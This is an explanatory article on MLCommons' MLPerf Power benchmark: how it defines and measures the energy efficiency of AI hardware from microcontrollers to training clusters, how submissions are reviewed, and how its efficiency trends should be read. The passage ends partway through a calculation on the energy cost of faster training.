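# MLPerf Power: how MLCommons measures the energy efficiency of AI hardware

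## What MLPerf Power measures and where it came from

MLPerf Power measures how much electricity a computer uses while it runs a standard artificial intelligence (AI) workload. It is part of MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that time AI hardware, and it adds a power measurement to the existing speed tests. Speed and power together give the machine's energy efficiency, which is the amount of AI work it does per unit of energy.

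MLPerf began in 2018, and the group behind it became MLCommons, an engineering consortium. MLCommons listed Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and NVIDIA among the members of its founding board. MLCommons (2025) reported more than 125 members and affiliates. Some members sell AI hardware, so they help write the rules for measuring it.

MLPerf Training times how long a system takes to train an AI model to a set accuracy. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. Organisations run the tests on their own machines and submit the results in rounds. MLCommons aims for two training rounds and two inference rounds a year. A review committee and other members check the submissions before MLCommons publishes them.

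For inference, the software that controls the power meter comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a separate non-profit that sets benchmarks for computers of all kinds. SPEC (2024) reported a membership of more than 120 vendors, universities, research organisations and government agencies.

### Watts, joules and samples

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a server that draws a steady 500 watts uses 1.8 million joules, or half a kilowatt-hour, in an hour. A buyer can't judge the server's efficiency from its power draw alone, because efficiency also depends on how much work the server does.

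The fix is to divide speed by power. Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues (2024), in *MLPerf Power*, the paper that sets out the method, define efficiency for throughput tests as

$$\frac{\text{samples per second}}{\text{watts}} = \frac{\text{samples per second}}{\text{joules per second}} = \text{samples per joule}$$

A sample is one unit of input, such as an image to classify or a question to answer. A hypothetical server that handles 1,000 samples per second at an average of 500 watts processes 2 samples per joule, or uses 0.5 joules per sample. Cutress (2021), in *MLPerf Inference v1.0*, reported a real result from the first round with power figures, in which a Gigabyte server with five Qualcomm accelerator cards averaged 598 watts at 1,777.9 queries per second. That is just under 3 queries per joule.

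Other tests give the machine one sample at a time and measure latency, the delay before it answers. For these, the useful efficiency figure is energy per inference, which is the delay multiplied by the power draw. A device that draws 2 watts and takes 0.05 seconds to process a sample uses 0.1 joules. This measure suits the small always-on detectors in MLPerf's tests, such as a chip that waits for a spoken wake word. They process a little sensor data and return to standby, often working less than 5% of the time, so they rarely run at the sustained full speed that samples per second would measure.

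To get a latency score in which higher is better, Tschand and colleagues invert the energy (0.1 joules becomes 10 per joule) and treat the result as comparable with samples per joule. This causes no problem in the arithmetic, since a sample is only a count, but the two kinds of test still differ. A server with a large batch can spread its fixed power draw over many samples, which a device that handles one sample at a time cannot do.

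Systems in a given training test can be compared by their energy to train, which is the total energy used between the start and the end of the run. No ratio is needed because every system trains the same model to the same accuracy.

### Why the whole machine

Under the power rules in MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference v2.0* (2022), submitters measure power "at the wall". The reading covers everything the test uses, including the host processor, the accelerators (the chips that do most of the AI arithmetic), the memory and the fans, as well as losses in the power supply.

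MLPerf Power measures the whole system, although measuring only the accelerators would be much easier and would capture a large share of the power. Tschand and colleagues reject the accelerator-only approach because the parts of a machine are busy at different times. During training, the accelerators work while the model makes predictions and computes corrections to itself, the network works while the accelerators exchange those corrections, and the ordinary processors work while data load. An accelerator-only figure misses the energy used by the other parts, and the amount missed presumably varies between designs, so no standard allowance would correct for it. Cutress noted that submitters may add chip-level readings to their documentation, but only the system figure is official.

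Thermal design power (TDP), which is listed on a chip's data sheet, is the heat that the chip's cooling must be able to remove, so it is a design limit rather than a record of use. A power supply's rating is also a maximum, with margin for spikes and redundancy. Both "often grossly overestimate actual power consumption", according to Tschand and colleagues. These ratings are also a poor way to compare machines, because two chips with the same TDP can draw quite different amounts of power on the same job, and an efficiency benchmark is meant to measure that difference.

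Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other overheads use half as much energy as the computers. Including PUE in an efficiency score can rank a less efficient server higher because its building is more efficient. Suppose server A does 2 samples per joule in a building with a PUE of 1.5, and server B does 1.5 samples per joule in a building with a PUE of 1.1. With the buildings' overheads included, A falls to 1.33 samples per joule and B to 1.36. Tschand and colleagues make this objection in general terms and add that reviewers have no workable way to verify PUE claims from many different submitters.

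Because the measurement excludes the building, it can favour liquid-cooled servers over air-cooled ones. An air-cooled server has fans inside the case, and their power counts towards its total. A server with direct liquid or immersion cooling relies for much of its cooling on equipment elsewhere in the data centre, whose power isn't measured. Tschand and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work. Separate storage machines are also excluded, so "full system" in practice means the computers and, in training, the network that joins them. In 2025 MLCommons named the cooling system among the components that need measuring, but as a goal rather than something the benchmark already did.

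### From inference to training

MLCommons' power working group began with machines that run on wall power. The MLCommons *Power* page lists integration with MLPerf Inference v1.0 as the first deliverable, and battery-powered systems and training as part of the roadmap. The v1.0 results came out in April 2021. Power measurement was optional, and about 860 results included it, most of them from one company, Krai.

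MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for very small devices such as the chips in sensors, followed in June 2021. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), the paper that introduced it, covers accuracy, latency and energy. MLCommons developed Tiny with the Embedded Microprocessor Benchmark Consortium (EEMBC) (TMCnet, 2021), and SPEC had no part in the energy measurement. Kanter (2021), then MLCommons' executive director, credited an EEMBC engineer with contributing the energy-measurement framework. EEMBC also wrote the rules for collecting energy readings and accepts only scores collected with its own software.

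Power measurement for training took three more years. A large training cluster may hold thousands of machines, often in a secure site or a cloud company's data centre, so wiring a meter to each one is impractical. The working group instead chose telemetry, the readings from sensors already built into servers and racks, and allowed estimates for network switches that cannot report their own power. The first results came with Training v4.0 on 12 June 2024. Kanter (2024), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Training on new benchmarks, results and power measurement*, thanked the group's leaders for "finishing what we began many years ago".

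All the power figures in that round came from one newcomer, Sustainable Metal Cloud, which runs servers immersed in cooling fluid. Its test based on the language model GPT-3 ran on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and used 468 kilowatt-hours, according to the company's *The world's first MLPerf® Training power consumption results* (2024). The company also advertised data-centre savings, but it based these on its own PUE estimate, which MLCommons did not verify. Lenovo first submitted power measurements in the training round of June 2025 (MLCommons, 2025).

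MLCommons called its technique the "first and only method to accurately measure full system power draw" for both cloud and on-premise systems in its 2024 press release, *New MLPerf Training Benchmark Results Highlight Hardware and Software Innovations*. That is a strong claim for a method that relies on each submitter's own sensors, allows estimates for the network and leaves out external cooling.

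The paper by Tschand and colleagues appeared in 2024, and members of the working group presented it in 2025 at HPCA, a leading conference on computer architecture. It contains 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, only 12 of them from training. Its authors are mostly the people who built the method, and they work for companies such as NVIDIA, Meta, Intel, Dell, Google and Sustainable Metal Cloud. The paper lists eleven requirements for a good power benchmark, compares earlier work against them, and rates MLPerf Power as meeting all eleven. One requirement is physical measurement with a power analyser, a meter that records voltage, current and power. That rating is justified for inference but hard to justify for training, which uses telemetry instead of an analyser. MLCommons qualifies the requirement in its own summary of the paper, calling for an analyser "where feasible".

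### The SPEC software and its licence

SPEC already had fifteen years of experience with measuring server efficiency. In January 2006 it started work on what it describes as the first industry-standard benchmark of both power and performance for servers, which it released in December 2007. Regulators also use a later SPEC tool for rating server efficiency. The US Environmental Protection Agency has required the tool's results for Energy Star server certification since 2013, and the European Union and Japan adopted its metrics in 2019.

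MLCommons wanted one piece of this work, PTDaemon. Power analysers from different makers have different command protocols, so without a common layer every benchmark would need code for every meter. PTDaemon runs in the background, controls the analyser and gives the benchmark software one network interface whatever the model of meter. Klaus-Dieter Lange, who chairs the SPEC committee that maintains PTDaemon, explains in *Updated PTDaemon Interface Meets Today’s Industry Needs* that it runs on a second computer so that recording the measurements cannot disturb the workload under test.

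Under SPEC's general licence (2023), a user may run PTDaemon only with the SPEC product that includes it, so MLCommons needed a separate agreement. According to the 2022 rules, SPEC licensed the program to MLCommons members solely for use within the MLPerf Power workflow. MLCommons staff grant access only after an authorised representative of a member organisation signs a user agreement. MLCommons' *Power Measurement* instructions still require this signature.

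Outside researchers can study nearly all of the inference toolkit except the program that controls the meter. MLCommons publishes its own measurement scripts under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, only members and approved test partners may submit results for review. Anyone else who reports an MLPerf score for a product must label it unverified.

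SPEC updated PTDaemon on 22 February 2024, adding support for ZES's LMG600 series of analysers, multi-channel measurement on three ZES families, and temperature sensors on Linux. The most important change for AI is that PTDaemon now detects and invalidates readings on several analysers when the current's peaks are too high for the meter's settings. Some AI systems, particularly low-power ones, draw current in sharp spikes. This gives the current a high crest factor, the ratio of its peak to its effective average, and a meter can misread it. Tschand and colleagues saw larger errors of this sort with power adapters under 75 watts. SPEC's *PTDaemon® Interface* page lists version 1.11.4, from February 2026, as the latest.

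The two sides' statements from April 2021 overlap a good deal. Lange said that measuring the power use of machine learning would be critical to sustainability goals around the world, and hoped for widespread adoption. Arun Tejusve Raghunath Rajan of MLCommons, a chair of the power group and later second author of the paper, wanted a metric showing how much energy different levels of AI performance require. His fellow chair Sachin Idgunji spoke of transparency. In 2024 Raghunath Rajan welcomed SPEC's continued updates, and Lange urged users, especially those with machine learning workloads, to install the new version.

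### The range of systems covered

The measured submissions that Tschand and colleagues describe range from 5.64 milliwatts, for a device in the Tiny category, to about 500 kilowatts, for a training cluster, a factor of nearly 90 million. This is narrower than the "from microwatts to megawatts" range that MLCommons advertises for MLPerf Power.

The microwatt figures are averages over everyday use. A chip that draws 5.64 milliwatts while working, and works 5% of the time, averages about 280 microwatts, ignoring standby draw. Tschand and colleagues estimate that the largest systems in MLPerf Training draw around 10 megawatts and those in MLPerf HPC, a benchmark for scientific supercomputers, around 30, but the organisations that ran them submitted only speeds.

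MLPerf Power does not cover phones, although they fall in the middle of its range. MLCommons listed mobile devices as covered when it announced the paper, but the paper contradicts this. A phone's power use is hard to measure because the phone runs off a battery, and connecting it to an external supply changes how it behaves. Its radios and sensors also draw varying amounts of power in the background, and it slows down when it gets hot. The working group has tried low-power direct-current analysers on phones but has not settled on a standard. Nothing suggests that this has changed. When MLCommons (2026) released version 6.0 of its phone benchmark in June 2026, it described new speed and accuracy tests for language models but did not mention power.

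Power figures have also appeared for MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLPerf benchmark that tests systems that serve AI agents. Writing for NVIDIA, Koparkar (2026) cites an "operating power" of 100.89 kilowatts for one NVIDIA system, in a result still awaiting verification, and exactly 60 kilowatts for another in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. Koparkar does not explain how either number was obtained. They may be meter readings, telemetry or ratings, so they should not be treated as MLPerf Power measurements.

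## How to measure a system's power during a benchmark run

To measure power, testers add a meter and a second computer to an ordinary MLPerf run. For servers, the meter is a power analyser at the wall. Microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside sensors and gadgets, need more precise instruments. Training clusters use telemetry.

### Servers

The submitter first wires the analyser between the wall and the server, so that the server's current flows through it. MLCommons suggests using an adapter to avoid cutting the mains cable. Most submitters have used Yokogawa analysers, and MLCommons says a new single-channel model costs about $3,000. MLCommons' rules for Inference v2.0 prohibit batteries in the supply line, presumably because a battery charged before the run could supply energy that the analyser doesn't record.

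Next, the submitter connects the analyser to a separate computer, the director, which runs PTDaemon and logs the readings. The director and the system under test synchronise their clocks using the Network Time Protocol, because the system under test records when the benchmark starts and stops, while the director records the power. If a server draws 500 watts at work and 200 watts idle, a three-second difference between the clocks puts three seconds of idling into a 60-second window. This lowers the average to 485 watts and makes the server look 3% more efficient than it is. The error appears in the power log as a stretch of low readings at one end of the window.

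The analyser also needs the right voltage and current ranges, because part of its error depends on the range. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) test other power readings against a calibrated ZES analyser, whose accuracy they give as 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. A 500-watt reading could be off by about 2 watts on a 4,000-watt range, compared with 0.75 watts on a 1,000-watt range. A range that is too small is worse, because the analyser can't record the peaks. The submitter therefore does a ranging run, in which the analyser chooses its ranges automatically while the server runs the real workload.

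The software then fixes those ranges for the test run. MLCommons forbids automatic ranging during this run, and SPEC forbids it in its own power submissions. An analyser can lose or distort readings while it changes range, which would appear in the log as a gap or jump with no matching change in the workload.

LoadGen, the MLPerf program that sends work to an inference system, timestamps the start and end of the test run. The software then averages the power readings taken between the two timestamps. The power figure covers only the performance phase, not the separate runs that check accuracy and compliance. According to Tschand and colleagues, a workload that finishes in under 60 seconds repeats until it reaches 60 seconds, so that a brief fluctuation can't dominate the average. Longer workloads run to the end.

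Speed and power must come from the same run. Suppose a server handles 1,000 samples per second at 500 watts in one run, and 900 at 430 watts in another. Its efficiencies are 2.0 and 2.09 samples per joule. A submitter who combined the higher speed with the lower power would get 2.33, which the server never achieved.

Small power adapters draw current in spikes, which makes it harder to choose the meter's range. The range has to be high enough for the spikes, so the average current falls near the bottom of it, where the fixed part of the meter's error is largest relative to the reading. Where SPEC's software rejects such readings, the submitter sees an invalid run. With other meters, the only sign of the problem may be results that vary from run to run.

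### Tuning for speed or for efficiency

Getting the last few per cent of speed from a chip usually takes a lot of power, so a submitter has to decide what to tune for. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes this choice for a cluster of NVIDIA GB200 processors. In its simulations of training, lowering each GPU's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts slowed the GPU by 5%, and lowering it to 900 watts slowed the GPU by 12%.

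Measuring only the GPUs' power would have led to the wrong choice of power limit. Limiting each GPU to 900 watts raised efficiency per watt of GPU power by 17%, compared with 14% at 1,000 watts. But each GPU also needs a share of the processors and network, whose power doesn't fall with the GPU's limit. With those included, the cluster did 9% more work within a fixed power budget at 1,000 watts per GPU, but only 6% more at 900.

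Dell tunes its "MaxQ" submissions for efficiency in this way, giving up some speed for a larger saving in power. The loss of speed can be very small. Tschand and colleagues followed the same edge system (a machine that runs AI outside a data centre, near its users) through four versions of an image-classification test. Software changes raised its efficiency by 28% and reduced its speed by less than 1%.

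MLCommons' v2.0 rules limit this tuning to settings that a customer could use. Power management must work without manual intervention, and a product on general sale must use power-management software that is ready for general release. Submitters also list their settings in a file. Under the same-run rule, an entry tuned for efficiency must report the lower speed from that run.

### Microcontrollers

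When a chip draws only a few milliwatts, the measuring equipment can easily distort the result. The signal lines from the host computer can supply some of the chip's power without it passing through the meter, which makes the chip look more efficient than it is. A chip that keeps running after its power supply is disconnected has this problem. Tschand and colleagues prevent the problem with a circuit that electrically isolates the chip from the host.

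An ordinary computer can't time such short tasks precisely either, so the host sends its command through an Arduino, a simple controller board. The command specifies how many inferences to run. The chip switches one of its pins at the start and end of the run, and the energy monitor records these signals alongside the voltage and current. The host adds up the energy used between the two signals and divides it by the number of inferences. If 1,000 inferences take 10 seconds at 5 milliwatts, they use 50 millijoules, or 0.05 millijoules each.

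EEMBC's rules block several ways of making a chip look frugal:

- The board may have only one power supply, and all the energy must come through the monitor. A submitter can't charge a capacitor beforehand and run from that.
- The room must be at least 21°C, because temperature affects how much current a chip leaks.
- The chip must be a typical specimen of a part that anyone can buy.

Submitters may, however, disconnect parts of the board that the test doesn't use. This allowance doesn't extend to edge systems, so the power drawn by a Wi-Fi radio that the submitter can't switch off counts towards the total.

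### Training clusters

Each server (node) in a training cluster has sensors that measure its power. Submitters read them through IPMI or Redfish, two standard interfaces for managing servers remotely. Tschand and colleagues recommend reading them "out of band", through the server's management hardware instead of its operating system, so that the measurement interferes less with the training job.

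Some sites can measure power only at the power distribution unit (PDU), which feeds several nodes. MLPerf accepts PDU readings if every node on the unit takes part in the run. Otherwise, the total includes power drawn by idle machines. If six nodes at 10 kilowatts each share a PDU with two idle nodes at 2 kilowatts each, the meter shows 64 kilowatts, and the run appears to use almost 7% more energy than it did. The log also includes the extra 4 kilowatts before and after the run.

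MLPerf's software takes the start and stop times from the training log, adds up each component's power between them, and sums the results:

$$E = \sum_i \int_{t_{\text{start}}}^{t_{\text{stop}}} P_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $P_i(t)$ is the power of node or switch $i$ at time $t$. For example, a system with two nodes at a steady 10 kilowatts each and a switch at a steady 1 kilowatt draws 21 kilowatts in total. In 600 seconds it uses 21,000 watts × 600 seconds = 12.6 million joules (12.6 MJ). One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ, so this equals 3.5 kilowatt-hours.

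Submitters may estimate the power of switches that they can't measure if they document the method. Estimates based on maximum ratings are probably too high. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that servers with eight H100 GPUs averaged at most 76% of their 10.2-kilowatt rating, even on demanding training jobs. The study's data included the power logs from Training v4.0.

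Still, a poor estimate of switch power has only a small effect on the total. The planners of the GB200 cluster allowed 11.1 kilowatts for switches per pair of racks, about 11% of the racks' own power. If a submitter's estimate of that switch power were off by 20%, the total would be off by about 2%.

Where the sensors sit can matter more. In the same cluster's power budget, a rack draws about 56 kilowatts of alternating current, which becomes 53 kilowatts of direct current after conversion. A sensor placed after the power supplies would therefore miss about 6% of the energy. Firmus' *Global leadership*, a vendor's account of the Training v4.0 measurements, describes readings taken at the rack's power shelves, "as far upstream as possible". TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, requires submitters who adjust their figures for power losses to report how they determined those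 losses.

### How accurate the sensors are

MLPerf asks training submitters to document the accuracy of their telemetry, but the documentation can be wrong. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) cites a test of Dell's IPMI power readings that found severe aliasing errors despite a documented accuracy of 1%.

Aliasing occurs when a sensor samples a repeating pattern too slowly. Suppose a node alternates between 10 kilowatts for one second and 6 kilowatts for the next. A sensor that takes an instantaneous reading every two seconds might record 10 every time, or 6 every time, when the true average is 8. The log would show a steady line, with no sign of the error. Training is vulnerable because its power rises and falls as the GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging data. Newkirk and colleagues report that the nodes in the v4.0 logs recorded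 power about every two seconds. Sensors that average power between readings reduce the problem.

The GB200 study compared power-supply sensors with an oscilloscope on a rack's input and with sensors on the panels that feed several racks. The power-supply readings were consistently too high, which the study attributes to averaging methods and to a cautious design that avoids under-reporting. Taking the 70th percentile of each minute's power-supply readings brought them close to the panels' maximum readings. However, submitters can't simply copy this correction, because it was designed to avoid overloads and a benchmark needs accurate average power.

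Other servers may have the opposite error. Agusti, Caron and colleagues (2025) warn in *PPEM-BM* that built-in sensors vary in quality and calibration and do not always measure a server's total power. Of the 132,011 servers in their data from the hosting company OVHcloud, only 1,076 had power sensors in their power supplies. They consider PDUs that meter each outlet accurate but expensive to install at scale.

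Researchers have tested GPU sensors more often. These sensors can't provide an official MLPerf figure, but many other energy estimates depend on them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites NVIDIA's stated error of ±5%, which applies to steady loads, and a study that confirmed it. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) cites a finding that nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool, samples only about 25% of the running time on recent GPUs and so under-reports energy. The error could be much larger on older GPUs. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) describes a test of two models in which it reached 73%.

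Kocher and colleagues found that nvidia-smi was less reliable over short measurements. They trained 500 small models on one GPU of a four-H100 server and compared nvidia-smi with their calibrated analyser. The correlation between the two was 0.64 for single passes through the training data, which averaged about 12 seconds in the worst-affected cases, and 0.99 for complete training runs. In 39% of the passes, nvidia-smi returned far too few samples, a problem the researchers fixed by reading directly from NVIDIA's underlying software library.

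However, a high correlation doesn't show that a sensor is accurate, because one that always reads 20% low would still correlate perfectly with the meter. Chip sensors also miss much of the power a server draws. With the machine idle, the analyser measured 783 watts more than the processor, memory and GPU readings combined.

### What the measurement leaves out

MLPerf Power counts the energy used during the training run, but not the energy used to prepare data beforehand. Tschand and colleagues also exclude preprocessing that happens during the run, but a whole-node sensor can't measure that energy separately, so it presumably ends up in the total. Storage counts only if it is inside the compute nodes.

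Cooling outside the server is the most awkward omission. MLCommons (2025) wants it counted, but the working group still has no method for doing so. Many machines share the same cooling equipment, so someone has to decide how much of its power to attribute to the job under test.

The planners of the GB200 cluster allowed about 0.3 kilowatts per rack for fans inside the servers and about 1.6 kilowatts for separate units that cool the liquid. A meter on the compute rack would include the fans but not the cooling units, which use about 3% as much power as the servers. Any further cooling in the building would add to the unmeasured power. A 3% gap could reverse the ranking of two machines with similar efficiency, but it hardly matters when one is twice as efficient as the other.

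### Larger systems and newer rules

MLCommons has relaxed its rules on power analysers since 2022. The v2.0 rules allowed one Yokogawa analyser per system and did not cover disaggregated systems, which spread their components over separate machines. MLCommons' current instructions accept any analyser that SPEC has certified for PTDaemon, and the sample configuration includes two analysers. Tschand and colleagues describe inference set-ups in which several analysers measure one system or one analyser measures several systems.

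Wall meters are still awkward for the largest inference systems. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* describes a 2026 submission with 288 GPUs in four racks. The GB200 cluster's planners allotted 49 kilowatts to each rack, which holds half as many GPUs as a rack in the 2026 system, so the four racks might draw around 400 kilowatts. Engineers often measure such large currents with external sensors, but SPEC doesn't allow these in its own submissions. A submitter who followed SPEC's rule would need many analysers.

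There has been less progress in measuring the energy used by liquid cooling. The current instructions for inference don't explain how to meter it. For training, Tschand and colleagues ask submitters to describe their cooling, but not to measure its energy. MLCommons' 2024 submission rules also require every system description to state the cooling type, so readers can at least tell when they are comparing a liquid-cooled machine with an air-cooled one.

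### Documents, review and audit

An inference submission includes the power and LoadGen logs from both the ranging run and the test run, and the analyser's settings. A training submission includes a power log for each node and switch, with notes on the telemetry's accuracy and any estimates.

Each submitter must review at least one other submission. MLCommons ranks submissions by their number of results and pairs those next to each other on the list. A reviewer who finds a fault files an objection that cites the relevant code and rule. The example timetable allows about a week each for filing objections, judging them and making corrections.

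The review committee includes the chairs of the power working group. If it can't reach a consensus, the submitting organisations decide by vote, with one vote each. They may vote on their own submissions, because MLCommons relies on a balance between competing interests rather than on neutral judges. The committee may waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%. Its deliberations are confidential.

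Competitors have good reason to look for mistakes, but for training power they can check little beyond the arithmetic and the documents. A sensor that always reads 5% low could go unnoticed because its logs would be consistent. Inference power is easier to check because the v2.0 rules require submitters to keep the system and its analyser unchanged until publication, so that an auditor can repeat the measurement. A reviewer may also try to reproduce the result on another machine, but supposedly identical parts vary, and the power supply may differ too. If the figures disagree, MLCommons advises the submitter to offer the original system for an audit.

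Any MLCommons member can still challenge a result after publication. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection. If they let it proceed, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short confidential report that includes the submitter's response.

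## How to read and check the efficiency results

MLCommons publishes its results in an interactive table, with one row for each combination of system and software. For inference tests that measure throughput, the power column gives watts, so the reader has to calculate samples per joule. For tests that measure latency, the column gives energy.

Not all rows are comparable. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, Closed division entries must use the same model as the reference version of the test, while Open division entries may use a different one. An Open entry may look efficient because its model is smaller. The table also separates systems that anyone can buy or rent, previews of coming products, and experimental or internal machines.

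Small differences between training results mean little. Submitters run each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. MLCommons puts the remaining variation in training time at very roughly ±5%, or ±2.5% for image tests. Energy use depends on how long the run takes, so it presumably varies by a similar amount, and a 3% lead could be due to chance. Published results can also change, so it's worth checking MLCommons' change log before quoting one.

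### Trends up to 2024

The 1,841 results that Tschand and colleagues analysed are submissions that companies chose to make over several years and four versions of the tests, rather than data from a designed experiment. They come from only 60 systems, about 30 results each on average, so many are from the same machine running different tests. Tschand told MLCommons that the data were enough for "a first set of qualitative insights", and that ten times as many results would support more specific recommendations. The direction of the trends therefore seems more reliable than their size.

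For each inference test, the study tracks samples per joule from version to version, relative to a baseline.

| Category | Results | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 590 | Over 100 times for the language models GPT-J and Llama 2 |
| Edge | 792 | Up to 4 times for BERT (an older language model) and RNN-T (speech recognition); about 1.5 times for ResNet (image classification) |
| Tiny | 447 | Over 1,000 times for ResNet; 79 to 596 times for the other three tests |
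| Training | 12 | No trend, because all 12 come from one round |

A large efficiency gain can mean that the latest entry is very efficient or that the first one was inefficient. Both probably contribute to the tiny category's gain. Its early entries presumably ran on ordinary microcontrollers, and later ones on chips with built-in neural processors.

Almost all of the efficiency gain in tiny devices came early. Over the last three versions in the study, efficiency levelled off in both the edge and tiny categories, and Tschand and colleagues conclude that designers need new approaches. But the results could also have levelled off because few companies submitted new chips, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

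The study's newest inference results are from version 4.1, in 2024, and its newest training results are from Training v4.0. Only a few measured training results have followed. Dell made the only power submission in Training v4.1, using a server with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and Lenovo submitted one in v5.0. In that round, MLCommons also replaced the GPT-3 test, which had provided the longest-running comparison for large models, with one based on the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Newer results therefore can't be compared directly with the 468 kilowatt-hours that Sustainable Metal Cloud reported for GPT-3.

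### Software, number formats and new chips

To isolate the effect of software, Tschand and colleagues matched data-centre submissions from consecutive versions that used the same host processor and the same number and type of accelerators. Efficiency rose in 89% of the pairs, and by more than half in 18%. Software probably accounts for most of the gains, but the researchers didn't track every configuration change. They suggest that untracked changes may explain the small declines in other pairs. Such changes, for example a lower power limit, could also explain some of the gains.

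Shorter number formats save energy because the chip has fewer bits to move and multiply. In the BERT test, the format a chip can use depends on the accuracy target, which is either 99% or 99.9% of the accuracy the model reaches with 32-bit numbers. Eight-bit integers are accurate enough for the 99% target. The 99.9% target required 16-bit floating-point numbers until new chips added an 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, which submitters used from version 3.1 onwards.

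With 16-bit numbers, the 99.9% accuracy version was about 50% as efficient as the 99% version on the same hardware. With FP8, it was about 85% as efficient. If a machine processes 10 samples per joule at the lower accuracy, it would process 5 at the higher accuracy with 16-bit numbers and 8.5 with FP8, a gain of 70%. Comparing the two versions on the same machine removes most of the effect of the newer chip, because the chip makes both versions more efficient.

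FP8 was still not widespread by the end of the study. Across data-centre submissions from version 3.1 onwards, systems were still half as efficient on average at the higher accuracy, and only three results showed a much smaller loss. MLCommons believes that the power results forced companies to make these optimisations. This is doubtful, because FP8 depended on new chips, which take years to design, and it also raises speed, which companies wanted anyway.

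The evidence on hardware is weaker. Tschand and colleagues compared successive versions of one AI chip on BERT, using the same software and number format. Speed rose to 1.72 times its original level, and power fell to 0.38 times its original level. They call this a fourfold gain in efficiency, but 1.72 ÷ 0.38 is 4.5. In their introduction, they give the speed gain as about 1.5 times, which would make the efficiency gain about 3.9. They note in a footnote that MLPerf did not verify these results, which are included only to show general trends.

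The study reports a hundredfold efficiency gain in about a year for GPT-J and Llama 2. Gains of 50% from software, 70% from FP8 and 4.5 times from new chips multiply to only about 11 times. The rest may come from weak first entries, since a single slow system with immature software could set the baseline.

For GPT-J, a change of units may also have inflated the gain. MLPerf reported GPT-J's speed in answers per second in version 4.0 and in tokens per second from version 4.1. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and Tschand and colleagues take a typical GPT-J answer to be 69 tokens long. If their trend chart compares the raw numbers, the change of units alone would produce a 69-fold jump. They describe converting the units for their chart of energy per answer, but not for the trend chart. The change of units can't explain Llama 2's gain, because version 4.0 already reported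 its speed in tokens. Either way, the hundredfold figure is not a good measure of how fast AI hardware improves.

### Energy per answer and energy per token

The amount of work in a sample differs from test to test. On the data-centre system that Tschand and colleagues use for comparison, ResNet uses 8.7 millijoules to classify an image, and Llama 2 70B uses 111.4 joules to answer a question, almost 13,000 times as much. This gap reflects the difference between the tasks, so it isn't evidence that one model is wasteful.

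Counting operations instead of samples doesn't solve the problem. DLRM-v2, a recommendation model, does about as much arithmetic per sample as ResNet but uses 2.3 times the energy. Tschand and colleagues attribute this to the energy used to move data to and from memory.

The unit matters most when comparing language models. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-J has 6 billion. Per answer, Llama 2 uses 4.2 times as much energy, which puts GPT-J at about 26.5 joules. But Tschand and colleagues also assume that Llama 2's answers are longer, at 292 tokens. Dividing by the assumed lengths removes the difference:

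$$\frac{111.4\ \text{J}}{292\ \text{tokens}} \approx 0.38\ \text{J per token} \qquad\qquad \frac{26.5\ \text{J}}{69\ \text{tokens}} \approx 0.38\ \text{J per token}$$

MLPerf measured GPT-J in answers and Llama 2 in tokens, so only GPT-J's energy per token and Llama 2's energy per answer depend on the assumed answer lengths. If GPT-J's typical answer were 100 tokens long instead of 69, for example, its energy per token would be 0.27 joules.

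The results also don't show that Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, generates text with as little energy as GPT-J, with 6 billion. The calculation attributes all the energy to the output, although the model also uses energy to process the input. In models like these, arithmetic grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. Llama 2 has 11.7 times as many parameters as GPT-J, but by the study's count it does only 4.4 times as much arithmetic per sample. If that count is right, GPT-J processes about 2.7 times as many tokens per sample, even though its answers are less than a quarter as long. Most of those tokens would then be input, and the energy used to process them makes GPT-J's short answers appear to take more energy than they do.

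Tschand and colleagues expect models with trillions of parameters to use several kilojoules per answer. They didn't measure a model that large, and their two main data points, which show equal energy per token, are a weak basis for a rule about size. Total size is an even worse guide to energy for some newer models that use only part of their parameters for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained in the June 2026 round.

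Energy per token works well for comparing two machines that run the same model on the same questions. Energy per answer is more useful for comparing two different models, if both do the same task to the same standard. GPT-J and Llama 2 did different tasks, so neither unit gives a fair ranking of them.

### The energy cost of faster training

Sustainable Metal Cloud ran the same training test on systems of three sizes, so its results show how much extra energy a faster run uses. The test fine-tunes Llama 2 70B, which means training the finished model further for a particular task. Firmus' *MLPerf Training V4.0* lists the times and energy, and the last two columns below are calculated from them.

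| H100 GPUs | Time (minutes) | Energy (MJ) | GPU-hours | Average power per eight-GPU server, including network (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.10 | 12.1 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 5.40 | 20.6 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 512 | 2.10 | 46.6 | 17.9 | 5.8 |

With perfect scaling, 64 times as many GPUs would finish in a 64th of the time, about 27 seconds, and use the same energy. In fact the time fell by 93%, to 7% of the original. The GPU-hours therefore rose by a factor of

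$$64 \times 0.07 \approx 4.5$$

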